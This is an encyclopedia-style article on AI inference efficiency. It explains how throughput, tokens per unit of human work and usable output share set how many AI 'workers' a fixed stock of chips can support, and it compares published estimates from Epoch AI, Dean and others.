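# Inference efficiency and how many AI workers a fixed stock of chips can run

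## Running AI models on a fixed stock of chips

Inference efficiency is the amount of useful output that a given amount of computing hardware produces when running a trained AI model, a process called inference. Many copies of a trained model can run at once, and the number depends on how much text the chips can produce and how much text each piece of work uses. Engineers can raise that number in several ways without buying more chips. These methods would matter most if the supply of computing hardware stopped growing, because they and improvements in the models themselves would then determine how much work AI can do.

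### How a model produces text

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well, and after that they normally stay fixed. Kimi K2.6, an open model that anyone can download, has about a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes at four bits each, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Epoch AI is a research organization that tracks trends in AI, and much of what outsiders know about the world's AI chips comes from its estimates.

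The model reads and writes tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. To produce each new token, the chips carry out a forward pass, in which they run the text through the model's layers, multiplying by the parameters, to compute a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and starts another pass, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes roughly a thousand passes.

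Inference has two stages. In prefill, the chips process the whole input in parallel. For each input token they compute keys and values, which are lists of numbers the model uses to relate later tokens to that one, and store them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. In decode, the model writes its output one token at a time, reading the cache to produce each new token and adding that token's keys and values to it. In Epoch AI's example, an input of 8,000 tokens fills about 280 megabytes of cache.

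Batch size is the number of requests a system processes together. During decode, the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory at every step, whether the step serves one user or several hundred, so batching lets many requests share each fetch. Larger batches produce more total tokens per second, up to a limit, but each user receives tokens more slowly.

Batching also lets many "copies" of a model share one set of parameters. A hundred simultaneous conversations can use the same 500 gigabytes of parameters, with a separate cache for each. Training a model takes vastly more computation than answering any one user, so the chips that trained it can run a great many instances of it afterwards. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, estimated that the clusters projected for about 2027 could run "millions of instances", in a passage that opens the essay *Counting AGIs*.

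### What a fixed stock is

A fixed chip stock is a set of AI chips that no longer grows or gets better hardware, though the software and models running on it may still improve.

Epoch AI estimates that chips typically last three to six years before they wear out or become obsolete. A "fixed" stock therefore has to mean one whose owners replace each retired chip with an equal one, which requires manufacturing between a sixth and a third of the stock every year.

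Analysts count chips in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines a chip's value in H100-equivalents as its peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic divided by the H100's. One of Google's TPUv7 chips, whose rate is about 2.3 times as high, counts as 2.3. This measure covers only arithmetic speed, but running a model also depends on how fast data moves out of memory and between chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. A stock could therefore stay constant in H100-equivalents while its capacity to run models grew, if the replacement chips had better memory. The definition of a fixed stock used here excludes this case.

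People use "hardware slowdown" for at least three situations. In the first, factories ship fewer new chips than the year before, though the stock still grows as long as shipments exceed retirements. In the second, which has already happened, shipments keep rising but by a smaller multiple each year. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which still means it doubles every nine months. In the third, new chips compute no faster than old ones, but the number of chips keeps growing.

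None of these gives a fixed stock by itself. Suppose the world owned 20 million H100-equivalents and froze its yearly spending at a level that bought 10 million more in the first year. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective per year, so the same budget would buy 13 million in the second year and about 17 million in the third. If no chips were retired, the stock would triple in three years without any growth in spending. A truly fixed stock is an extreme case and should not be read as a forecast, but assuming one helps show what software can do without more or better hardware.

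### The stock today

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running, since chips take a quarter or two to go from sale to operation. Cumulative sales had tripled during the year, so about 13 million of the 20 million were sold in 2025. If sales in 2026 were 2.5 times as high, the total would be near 50 million by the end of that year. Quarterly shipments are consistent with this rough estimate. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page.

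Two million chips is more than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers then had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separately calculates nearly the same number from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing. The estimates for the other laboratories are 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The DeepMind and Meta estimates are the least certain, because outsiders do not know how the parent companies divide their chips. Together the five laboratories had about 6 million, probably less than half of the world's running chips. The rest served smaller developers, open models,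 recommendation systems and other uses.

AI laboratories use only part of their computing for inference. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing about evenly between serving users and research and development. The share for research and development was larger in 2024, and most of it went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training.

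With a fixed stock of chips, a laboratory in OpenAI's position could double the number that serve users by giving up research and training. It could do this only once, and its models would stop improving.

### Why growth might slow

In 2024, Epoch AI concluded that training runs could probably keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, and that electric power would be the first constraint on that growth, followed by chip manufacturing. US data centers of all kinds had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts at the time. That might reach 90 gigawatts by 2030, of which Epoch AI allotted about 30 to AI. The most recent American power stations above 3 gigawatts had taken around five years to build. The 30-gigawatt figure now looks cautious, since AI was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide by July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page.

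The manufacturing bottlenecks in 2024 were advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Memory is still the bottleneck. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected memory shipments to estimate how many chips the industry can make through 2027. They estimated that those chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable current models.

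Financing also limits how fast computing power can grow. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. Five large cloud companies were on course to spend more on capital in the third quarter than their operations brought in. So far OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its computing power. In an example from Epoch AI, the two start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples. They reach 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five, after which they can grow only as fast as the whole industry. For the whole industry to grow fourfold a year, capital spending would have to more than double annually, even with chips getting cheaper. Doubling three times from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, which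 no one could finance unless AI had already greatly sped up economic growth.

How soon money will become the limiting constraint is disputed. Campbell Hutcheson, writing for Epoch AI in August 2026 about Anthropic's expansion, judged financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that the main trends will continue to the end of the decade, and lists a change in investors' mood, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most likely causes of a slowdown. Based on this evidence, a sharp fall in the growth rate around 2030 is plausible, but a complete stop would require something more, such as a war, a treaty or a collapse in investment.

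### The number of AI workers

An AI worker, as the term is used here, is the amount of running AI that does as much of a given kind of work as one full-time person, on tasks the AI can do. The number of AI workers that a stock of chips can support is

N = K × τ × q / w

K is the number of chips used for inference, which is smaller than the number a company has. Throughput, τ, is the number of tokens each chip produces per second across all the users it serves. Multiplying K by τ gives the total tokens these chips produce per second. The AI needs w tokens to replace one second of human working time, so dividing the total by w gives the seconds of human work done per second, or the equivalent number of people working at the same time. The share of that work that is usable is q.

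A million chips that each produce 1,000 tokens per second would together produce a billion tokens per second. If a kind of work needs 100 tokens for each second of human time, that is enough for 10 million workers, assuming everything succeeds. If half of the work is usable, the number of workers falls to 5 million. This counts workers busy at the same moment. A count by yearly output would be higher because chips also run at night and at weekends.

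The round numbers leave out how much τ varies. For Nvidia's Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6, Epoch AI's totals work out to about 6,000 output tokens per second per chip when each request has 8,000 tokens of input, and about 150 when it has 128,000. Long documents and long agent sessions take far more chip time per output token, so a figure for τ means little unless the kind of work is specified.

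Most of the engineering methods raise τ. Quantization represents the model's numbers with fewer bits, so the chips have less data to move. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a small part of the parameters. Speculative decoding uses a faster drafter to propose several tokens, which the main model then checks in one pass. Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model runs faster but may fail more often, which raises τ but lowers q. Letting a model reason at length before it answers raises w, and usually q as well. Better training can lower w or raise q without changing τ. New hardware raises both K and τ, but a fixed stock of chips rules out both gains.

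Because the terms multiply, a change in one can offset a gain in another. Suppose quantization doubles τ to 2,000 and lowers q slightly, from 0.5 to 0.45. N rises from 5 million to 9 million. Now suppose the operator has the model reason for longer, which triples w to 300 and raises q to 0.9. N falls to 6 million, only one fifth more than the original 5 million, even though speed has doubled. The operator may well prefer the 6 million, since some of them can finish work that the 9 million could not.

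If K stops growing, N can rise only as far as τ and q can rise and w can fall. How far could N rise this way, and would that many more AI workers be enough to bring about the economic and scientific changes that people expect from AI?

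## What counts as one AI worker

A head count of AI workers depends heavily on w, the tokens needed per second of human work. No one has measured w for work in general, so people who publish head counts either choose a value or use a method that doesn't require one. Their choices give counts from 100,000 to 80 million workers for OpenAI's inference chips of late 2025.

### Four definitions

One approach equates a worker with the computing power of a human brain. In a 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged that 10^15 operations per second are probably enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so it counts as two workers. Forecasters could use this definition before any capable model existed, because it requires no data about AI models. It assumes that AI software turns arithmetic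 into useful work about as well as the brain does, and Carlsmith warned that such software might be very hard to create.

Others define one worker as whatever produces tokens as fast as a person thinks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used 100 tokens a minute in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Epoch AI uses 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, used 10 tokens a second, or 600 a minute. The head count varies up to sixfold depending on which of these rates is used. Using any of them means assuming that one model token accomplishes as much as a token's worth of human thought.

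Researchers can also measure w on particular tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has skilled people do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. Researchers can then count the tokens a model uses on the same tasks. This measure is based on finished work, so a model that uses extra tokens on digressions or backtracking gets a higher w. It assumes that the timed tasks resemble the work of interest, which is doubtful for most jobs outside software.

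The researcher must also decide which tokens to count. Milkweed's *Compute as People* quotes METR's figures for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. In an average eight-hour run, agents read about 29 million tokens and wrote about 499,000. That makes w about 17 if only written tokens count, and about 1,000 if tokens read count too.

Milkweed's own count of AI workers is based on cost. In METR's tests, about $80 of model use did what took people 13 hours, or roughly $6 per hour of human work. Milkweed puts Amazon's hourly rent for an H100 at about twice that, so half an hour of chip time replaces an hour of expert labor. Nvidia's installed stock at the end of 2024, about 4 million H100-equivalents, would then equal 8 million workers. This assumes that token prices reflect the chip time used, and the result is very sensitive to the rent. At $2 an hour, close to Epoch AI's figure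 for one-year rentals in 2024, $6 buys three hours of chip time, and the same stock equals only 1.3 million workers. Comparing the AI's cost with wages is more useful for judging whether anyone would hire it. An RE-Bench run cost about $123, while METR paid its human experts about $1,855 each.

The formula for N defines an AI worker in terms of work that people would otherwise do, as the timed-task approach does. This definition gives a separate number for each kind of work, not one for AI as a whole.

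### OpenAI's chips, step by step

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many human-equivalent workers OpenAI could deploy on tasks that its models could already do. OpenAI then had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used about 44% of them, or 480,000, for inference. Epoch AI estimated that chips doing inference run at 5% to 30% of their peak speed, which gave a total of about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably used 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, each token would take 100 to 600 billion operations, so the chips could process roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

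Epoch AI also estimated daily tokens from usage. ChatGPT was handling about 4 billion messages a day, which comes to 16 trillion tokens at an assumed 4,000 tokens per message. Adding a quarter for software developers who pay to use the model directly brings the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion. That order of magnitude is plausible, since Google had reported processing 980 trillion tokens in a month, or a little over 30 trillion a day.

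Epoch AI then converted tokens into people. A person thinking at 380 words a minute goes through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens would be the daily thinking of about 80 million people. Because GPT-5's tokens may be worth more or less than human ones, Epoch AI also made a second estimate using METR's tasks, on which GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for what takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would do the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

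These figures count workers by daily output, so a stream of tokens that matches one person's working pace all day counts as three workers, one for each eight-hour shift. N is the number of workers busy at the same moment, so it is a third of these figures. The 19 trillion tokens a day equal 220 million a second, which gives a τ of about 460 tokens per second for each H100-equivalent.

| Definition | Tokens per second of human work (w) | Workers by daily output | Workers at one moment |
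|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of thought | 8.4 | 80 million | 26 million |
| Timed tasks, fewest tokens | 28 | 24 million | 8 million |
| Timed tasks, most tokens | 280 | 2.4 million | 0.8 million |
| Human brain | does not apply | 350,000 | 116,000 |

The brain method uses the same 10^25 operations a day, or 1.16 × 10^20 a second. That is enough for about 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. Epoch AI says this is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only 60 to 70 times as large. Part of the gap comes from the difference in working hours. If each simulated brain covers three eight-hour shifts, the gap falls to about 20 times.

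Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips has held up. In its later figures, OpenAI grew from 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, and steady growth would have brought it to about 1.2 million in early autumn. The uncertainty is mostly about tokens. The values of w in the table span a factor of 33, and the estimate of operations needed per token could be several times too high or too low.

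### Other head counts

Early estimates started from the chips used to train a model. Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2022 that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The number is so large because such a system was expected to need an enormous training run. For example, the computing power for a training run of 10^30 operations could instead run about 300 million copies for a year, if each copy needed 10^14 operations a second.

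Davidson applied the same reasoning to GPT-4. The chips that trained it performed about 3 × 10^18 operations a second, and the model needed perhaps 10^12 operations per token. That gives 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 workers at 10 tokens a second each. Aschenbrenner expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once AI reached human level, and expected them to run soon at ten times human speed or more. He assumed that better algorithms would keep the cost of a token roughly flat as models grew more capable.

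The assumption about future token costs can matter more than the choice of unit. The essay *Counting AGIs* (2024) applied several methods to one projected training cluster for 2030, at 13.3 tokens per second per worker. The cluster supports about 7,800 workers if the cost of a token rises in proportion to training computation, and 6 billion if the cost stays flat. The brain method gives 22 million.

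Head counts for 2026 use real chips and models, but they often count copies of a model without measuring how much work the copies do. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blog post, defines a digital employee as an agent that writes 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week. It assumes that 3.6 million chips worldwide do inference, in eight-chip servers that each run 15 such agents, for a total of about 6.8 million agents. Its estimate of the chip stock is probably too low. If the same share of chips were used for inference, Epoch AI's estimate of 12 to 16 million running chips at the end of 2025 would raise the total to between 14 and 18 million agents.

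The same post also divides the industry's yearly revenue, about $90 billion, by what an agent would cost at each model's listed price. The result is 5.2 million agents on Claude Opus 4.6 and 310 million on the much cheaper DeepSeek V3.2, which is described in the post as too weak for the job. A cost-based count therefore needs a minimum standard of work, because otherwise the cheapest model always gives the highest count.

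Li and Bye count how many sessions of a model could run continuously on the chips that the industry can make from 2025 through 2027. Sessions of the most capable models would run for as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees work. The same chips could run 1.9 billion sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, which would match the weekly hours of 8 billion full-time employees. These figures compare only hours, and an agent may do far more or far less in an hour than a person does.

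*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) accompanied AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI overtakes human researchers within three years. Dean expected the leading company to devote 6% of its computing power to running AI researchers. This would support 300,000 copies of a model at 230 tokens a second each in early 2027, and 600,000 copies at 430 by the end of the year. The forecast's summary instead gives about a million copies at the end of the year, each running at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second. In total, that is two and a half times as many tokens as in the detailed calculation.

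| Estimate | Chips counted | One worker is | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky (2022) | Those that train the first human-level AI | A copy running for a year | Several hundred million |
| Davidson | Those that trained GPT-4 | 10 tokens a second | 300,000 |
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | Inference chips when AI reaches human level | 100 tokens a minute | Perhaps 100 million |
| *Counting AGIs* (2024) | A 2030 training cluster | 13.3 tokens a second | 7,800 to 6 billion |
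| Dean | 6% of the leading company's, late 2027 | A copy at 430 tokens a second | 600,000 |
| Milkweed | Nvidia's installed stock, end of 2024 | Half an H100 | 8 million |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's inference chips, late 2025 | Mix of thinking speed and timed tasks | 7 million |
| 01.me | World inference chips, early 2026 | A copy at 100 tokens a second | 6.8 million |
| Li and Bye | Chips made in 2025–2027 | 40 hours of a session per week | 140 to 700 million |

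Three of the results lie between 6 and 8 million by coincidence, since one covers a single company, the other two cover most of the world's chips, and their units differ. 01.me's 6.8 million agents would be about 80 million workers at Epoch AI's speed of thought, or between 2.4 and 24 million on METR's software tasks. Dean's 600,000 fast copies would equal about 26 million running at Davidson's 10 tokens a second.

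### The AI 2027 forecast so far

Dean's hardware forecast has held up well. Dean predicted a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and cumulative sales reached about 20 million. Dean expected the stock to grow 2.25-fold a year, whereas Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Dean also predicted that the leading company would average a million H100-equivalents during 2025. OpenAI averaged about 900,000, assuming steady growth.

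AI's abilities have improved more slowly than the scenario assumed. AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, reviewed its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, with computing power mostly on schedule. In the scenario, AI surpasses human programmers in early 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, later gave late 2029 as a median date for a similar milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to program. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved that date to mid-2028.

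Dean's head count for 2027 therefore depends on a reasonable forecast of chips and a doubtful forecast of what the copies could do. It also assumes that the average model size falls from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027, even as the AI goes from human-level research to far beyond it. Without that reduction in size, the chips could not run so many copies so fast.

### Fast copies and many copies

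One copy working at 50 times human speed and 50 copies working at human speed both count as N = 50, because either way they do 50 seconds of human work every second. But they can take different amounts of time to finish the same job. If a proof would take a person 50 hours and every step depends on the one before, the fast copy finishes in an hour, while the 50 slower copies cannot divide the work and still need 50 hours. The slower copies are better suited to 50 one-hour telephone interviews. The people on the line talk at human speed, so 50 copies finish in an hour, while a fast copy that takes one call at a time needs 50 hours.

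Waiting also limits the fast copy in ordinary work. If a person spends five hours of a ten-hour task waiting for test results or replies, a copy that thinks 50 times as fast still takes five hours and six minutes, just over half the person's time.

With a fixed stock of chips, running each worker faster also means a smaller N. In Dean's example, 1,000 specialized inference chips can run 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. Each fast copy is 30 times as fast as a slow one but uses the chips that could run 440 slow ones, so total output falls by a factor of about 15. Any value of τ therefore holds only for a particular speed per user. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a benchmark that runs many agents on a server at once. Its main result is total tokens per second, adjusted for the number of chips, their power use or their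 rental price, and it also tracks speed.

### Easy tasks and partial jobs

Translation shows how far w can vary. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. Suppose a professional translates 2,500 words in a day. A model that writes out the translation directly needs about 3,300 tokens, while the speed-of-thought definition would assign it 240,000. At 3,300 tokens per worker, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day would do the work of 5.7 billion translators, far more than the world could use. The same tokens would do the work of at most 24 million programmers by the timed-task method.

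On office software, by contrast, agents can match people's success rate but take more steps. 01.me reports that the best agent succeeded 72.7% of the time on OSWorld, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, against 72.4% for people. Agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps, and late steps could take three times as long as early ones. The post includes a guess, with no measurements behind it, that the same agent is 10 to 100 times as productive as a person at writing code and documents.

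Partial automation also complicates the count. Suppose a job has ten equally long tasks, and an AI can do nine of them but a person must do the tenth. Nine AI workers and one person can do the work of ten people. Another AI worker adds nothing unless another person joins too, so 10 million AI workers would need about 1.1 million people working with them. N measures capacity only for the nine tasks, but the economic effect also depends on capacity for the tenth.

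An AI that attempts all ten tasks but fails at one in ten is a separate case, which q accounts for. If someone checks each task and redoes the failures, q is 0.9. If the tasks form a chain and no one checks until the end, all ten must succeed, which has a probability of 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The same AI on the same chips then counts for 2.6 times as many workers in a firm that checks every step as in one that checks only at the end, before subtracting the labor spent on checking.

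Ratios are safer than totals when the unit is this uncertain. If engineers double τ and leave w and q unchanged, N doubles whether a worker needs 8 tokens a second or 280. The brain definition is a poor unit for a fixed chip stock because it is the only one that doesn't reflect this gain. It is based on how much arithmetic the chips can do, regardless of what the software does with it.

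## What limits the tokens a chip can produce

To run a language model, a chip has to fetch numbers from memory and do arithmetic on them, and its speed at each is limited. Throughput, the τ in the formula for N, depends on which takes longer for a given workload.

### Arithmetic and data movement

Engineers estimate the time for one step of inference with a simple rule:

t = max(t_arithmetic, t_data)

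Here t_arithmetic is the number of operations divided by the number the hardware can do per second, and t_data is the number of bytes moved divided by the memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can enter or leave memory. The rule takes the longer time rather than the sum because the chips can load the parameters for the next layer while they compute the current one. A step is compute-bound if the arithmetic takes longer and bandwidth-bound if the data movement does.

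In May 2026, Epoch AI applied this rule to Kimi K2.6 running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, which belong to the Blackwell generation. The rack can do 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second and move 576 terabytes a second, so it can do 1,250 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. One byte holds two of Kimi's 4-bit parameters, and each parameter needs a multiplication and an addition for every token that uses it, which makes four operations per byte for each token. To keep the arithmetic units busy, the chips therefore have to use each byte for about 300 tokens every time they read it.

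This is harder with Kimi, which uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. The chips have to process nearly 10,000 tokens together for the average parameter to be used for 300 of them.

### Prefill

In Epoch AI's main example, each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Because prefill is parallel, a single request nearly reaches 10,000 tokens by itself. For a batch of B requests, the arithmetic takes

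t_arithmetic = 8,000 × B × (2P / F₄ + A / F₈)

P is the number of active parameters, and F₄ and F₈ are the rack's speeds for 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. A is the work per token for attention, the calculation that relates each token to earlier ones:

A = 2 × (d_k + d_v) × context length × heads × layers

Here d_k and d_v are the lengths of the key and value lists, and heads are the separate attention calculations that each layer runs in parallel. With Kimi's numbers, the arithmetic for the parameters takes about 0.7 milliseconds per request, and attention brings the total to about 1 millisecond.

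Reading the 500 gigabytes of parameters takes 0.87 milliseconds and happens once per batch. Writing each request's 280-megabyte cache adds 0.0005 milliseconds. A batch of 100 requests needs about 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and less than 1 millisecond of data movement, so prefill is heavily compute-bound.

### Decode and batching

In decode, the full answer takes 1,000 steps, and at each one the chips read all the parameters and every user's cache. Over the whole answer, this takes

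t_data = 868 + 0.5B milliseconds

The arithmetic takes about 0.3B milliseconds for a batch of B users. Epoch AI uses 0.5B later in its calculation, but its own formula gives slightly less than 0.3B. Decode then stays bandwidth-bound at any batch size, because each extra user adds more memory-reading time than arithmetic time.

Batching still helps a great deal, because the 868 milliseconds spent reading parameters do not depend on the number of users. The formula gives these values for decode alone on an ideal rack:

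| Users in the batch | Time per step | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 ms | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 1,000 | 1.37 ms | 730,000 | 730 |
| 10,000 | 5.87 ms | 1.7 million | 170 |

With 100 users, the chips spend 95% of each step reading parameters. With 10,000 users, they spend 15% on parameters and the rest reading the caches, which users cannot share. The rack cannot exceed 2 million tokens a second at any batch size unless the caches get smaller.

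The caches also have to fit in memory. The rack has 13.4 terabytes, enough for the parameters and about 46,000 caches of 8,000 tokens each. At 128,000 tokens, a cache takes 4.5 gigabytes and the rack can hold fewer than 3,000.

### Running both stages together

Prefill leaves memory bandwidth idle, and decode leaves arithmetic idle. Serving software can use this by cutting long inputs into pieces and processing them alongside other users' decode steps, a method called chunked prefill. With perfect overlap, a batch takes

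t = max(1.3B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds

The 1.3B expression is the arithmetic for both stages, and the other is all the data movement. For 1,000 users, running prefill and then decode would take about 2.4 seconds and produce 420,000 output tokens a second. Overlapping them on the same chips with the same model cuts the time to 1.4 seconds and raises output to 730,000 tokens a second.

The two expressions are equal at about 1,090 users. Epoch AI puts this crossover near 870 because it uses the higher figure for decode arithmetic. Past the crossover, the rack is compute-bound and its output stays at about 770,000 tokens a second, or 670,000 with Epoch AI's figure, so adding users only slows generation for everyone.

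Longer inputs reduce the number of users at which the rack becomes compute-bound. Tripling an input's length means three times as many tokens each attend to three times as much text, so the attention arithmetic grows ninefold while the cache grows only threefold. Epoch AI finds that with 25,000 input tokens, the rack becomes compute-bound at about 130 users.

Epoch AI's fuller calculation adds speculative decoding and accounts for attention overlapping less neatly than the rest. It gives 610,000 output tokens a second for the rack. Epoch AI also quotes 640,000 in one place, but the lower number fits its total of 36 billion for all the racks it counts.

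### From the ideal rack to real ones

Real chips run well below their rated speeds. To correct its model for this, Epoch AI used InferenceX (formerly InferenceMAX), a public benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis runs on many kinds of chips and reruns as software changes. Before the correction, the model overestimated speeds in these tests by a factor of five on average, though by less at high throughput.

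Epoch AI then fitted three numbers to 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, and every step had a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds. The low bandwidth figure includes time spent moving data between chips, which Epoch AI's model leaves out. With these corrections, the estimate for a rack falls to about 400,000 output tokens a second.

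The simple formula gives nearly the same result. At 65% efficiency, each request needs 2 milliseconds of arithmetic instead of 1.3, and the delays add 5 seconds to a 1,000-token answer. Epoch AI assumes that users want at least 35 tokens a second, so the answer has to arrive within 28.6 seconds. That leaves time for about 11,800 requests at once, or about 410,000 tokens a second. A real rack therefore needs a much larger batch than the one at the ideal crossover, partly to spread the fixed delay over more requests.

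Much of this delay comes from kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip. A conventional system starts and stops many of them for every token. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe eight B200 chips, which use the same processor as the GB200, serving one user of GLM-5, a Chinese open model. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, the chips could produce about 3,000 tokens a second at 4 bits, but the fastest conventional system in the benchmark reached 256. TileRT, which runs the whole decode stage as one continuous kernel, reached 494 on eight B200s even though it used 8-bit numbers. It can serve only one request at a time, so its total output per chip is low.

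### The world total

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 racks of the newer GB300, together about 40% of the world's AI arithmetic capacity. Epoch AI estimates that these racks could produce 20 billion output tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6 when requests have 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion when they have 25,000, and 500 million when they have 128,000.

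Direct measurements suggest that the figure of 20 billion is too high for the software of early 2026. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* reports that in April the GB200 processed about 12,600 tokens a second per chip while giving each user 36 a second. InferenceX counts input and output tokens together, and only one in nine of these was output. That is about 1,400 output tokens a second per chip, or 100,000 per rack, a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate.

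The April runs did not use speculative decoding, which Epoch AI estimates gives a gain of 1.6 to 2 times, so perhaps half of the gap remains unexplained. Number formats may also matter. Epoch AI assumes that Kimi's 4-bit integers run at the chip's full 4-bit speed, but SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* found that on the B200 these integers gave about half the throughput of Nvidia's own 4-bit format. A world total of 5 to 10 billion would fit the April measurements better.

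Epoch AI calculates the long-context total as if every request were new and the chips had to process all 128,000 input tokens from the start, which is rarely the case with real agents.

### What serving software adds

A coding agent sends its whole conversation back to the model at every turn, with a little new text at the end. If the system has kept the cache from the previous turn, it can skip prefill for everything except the new part. Engineers call this prefix caching.

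*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) measured the effect of caching by replaying recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. On B300 chips running 384 sessions at once, about 92% of the input was already cached. At that rate, a median request leaves about 7,000 tokens for prefill, fewer than in Epoch AI's short example. The chips still have to read the whole cache for every output token, so caching makes agent work depend less on arithmetic and more on memory bandwidth.

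Memory size then limits how many agents a chip can serve well. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200, and after storing the model's parameters, the B300s in this test had room to cache 43 million tokens, compared with 22 million for the B200s. When the B200s ran 196 sessions, only 73% of the input was cached in the chips' own memory, and nearly 20% more was in the server's ordinary memory. Fetching a cache from there is slower, but usually still faster than recomputing it. Quilici and colleagues report one test in which reloading 32,000 tokens took 0.32 seconds, while recomputing them took about 2.5 seconds.

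Small faults in this software can waste most of a chip's work. An AMD program for running models found matching caches but discarded more than nine in ten of them because a small part of each was missing. After engineers fixed this, the share of input the program reused rose from 5.6% to 96%.

Operators can also run prefill and decode on separate machines. When the stages share chips, a long new input delays answers already under way, and chunked prefill only reduces this delay. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes how separate pools let operators match the machines to the work. For 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, the setups with the highest total output use up to four prefill groups for each decode group, while those that serve each user fastest reverse the ratio. However, the system has to send every cache across the network before decode can begin.

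Spreading one copy of a model over more chips helps too, because each chip then reads a smaller part of the model at every step. With DeepSeek R1, an older model of about 670 billion parameters, 32 chips sharing one copy each read about 21 billion parameters per step. If the same chips were split into four groups of eight, with one copy per group, each chip would read four times as much.

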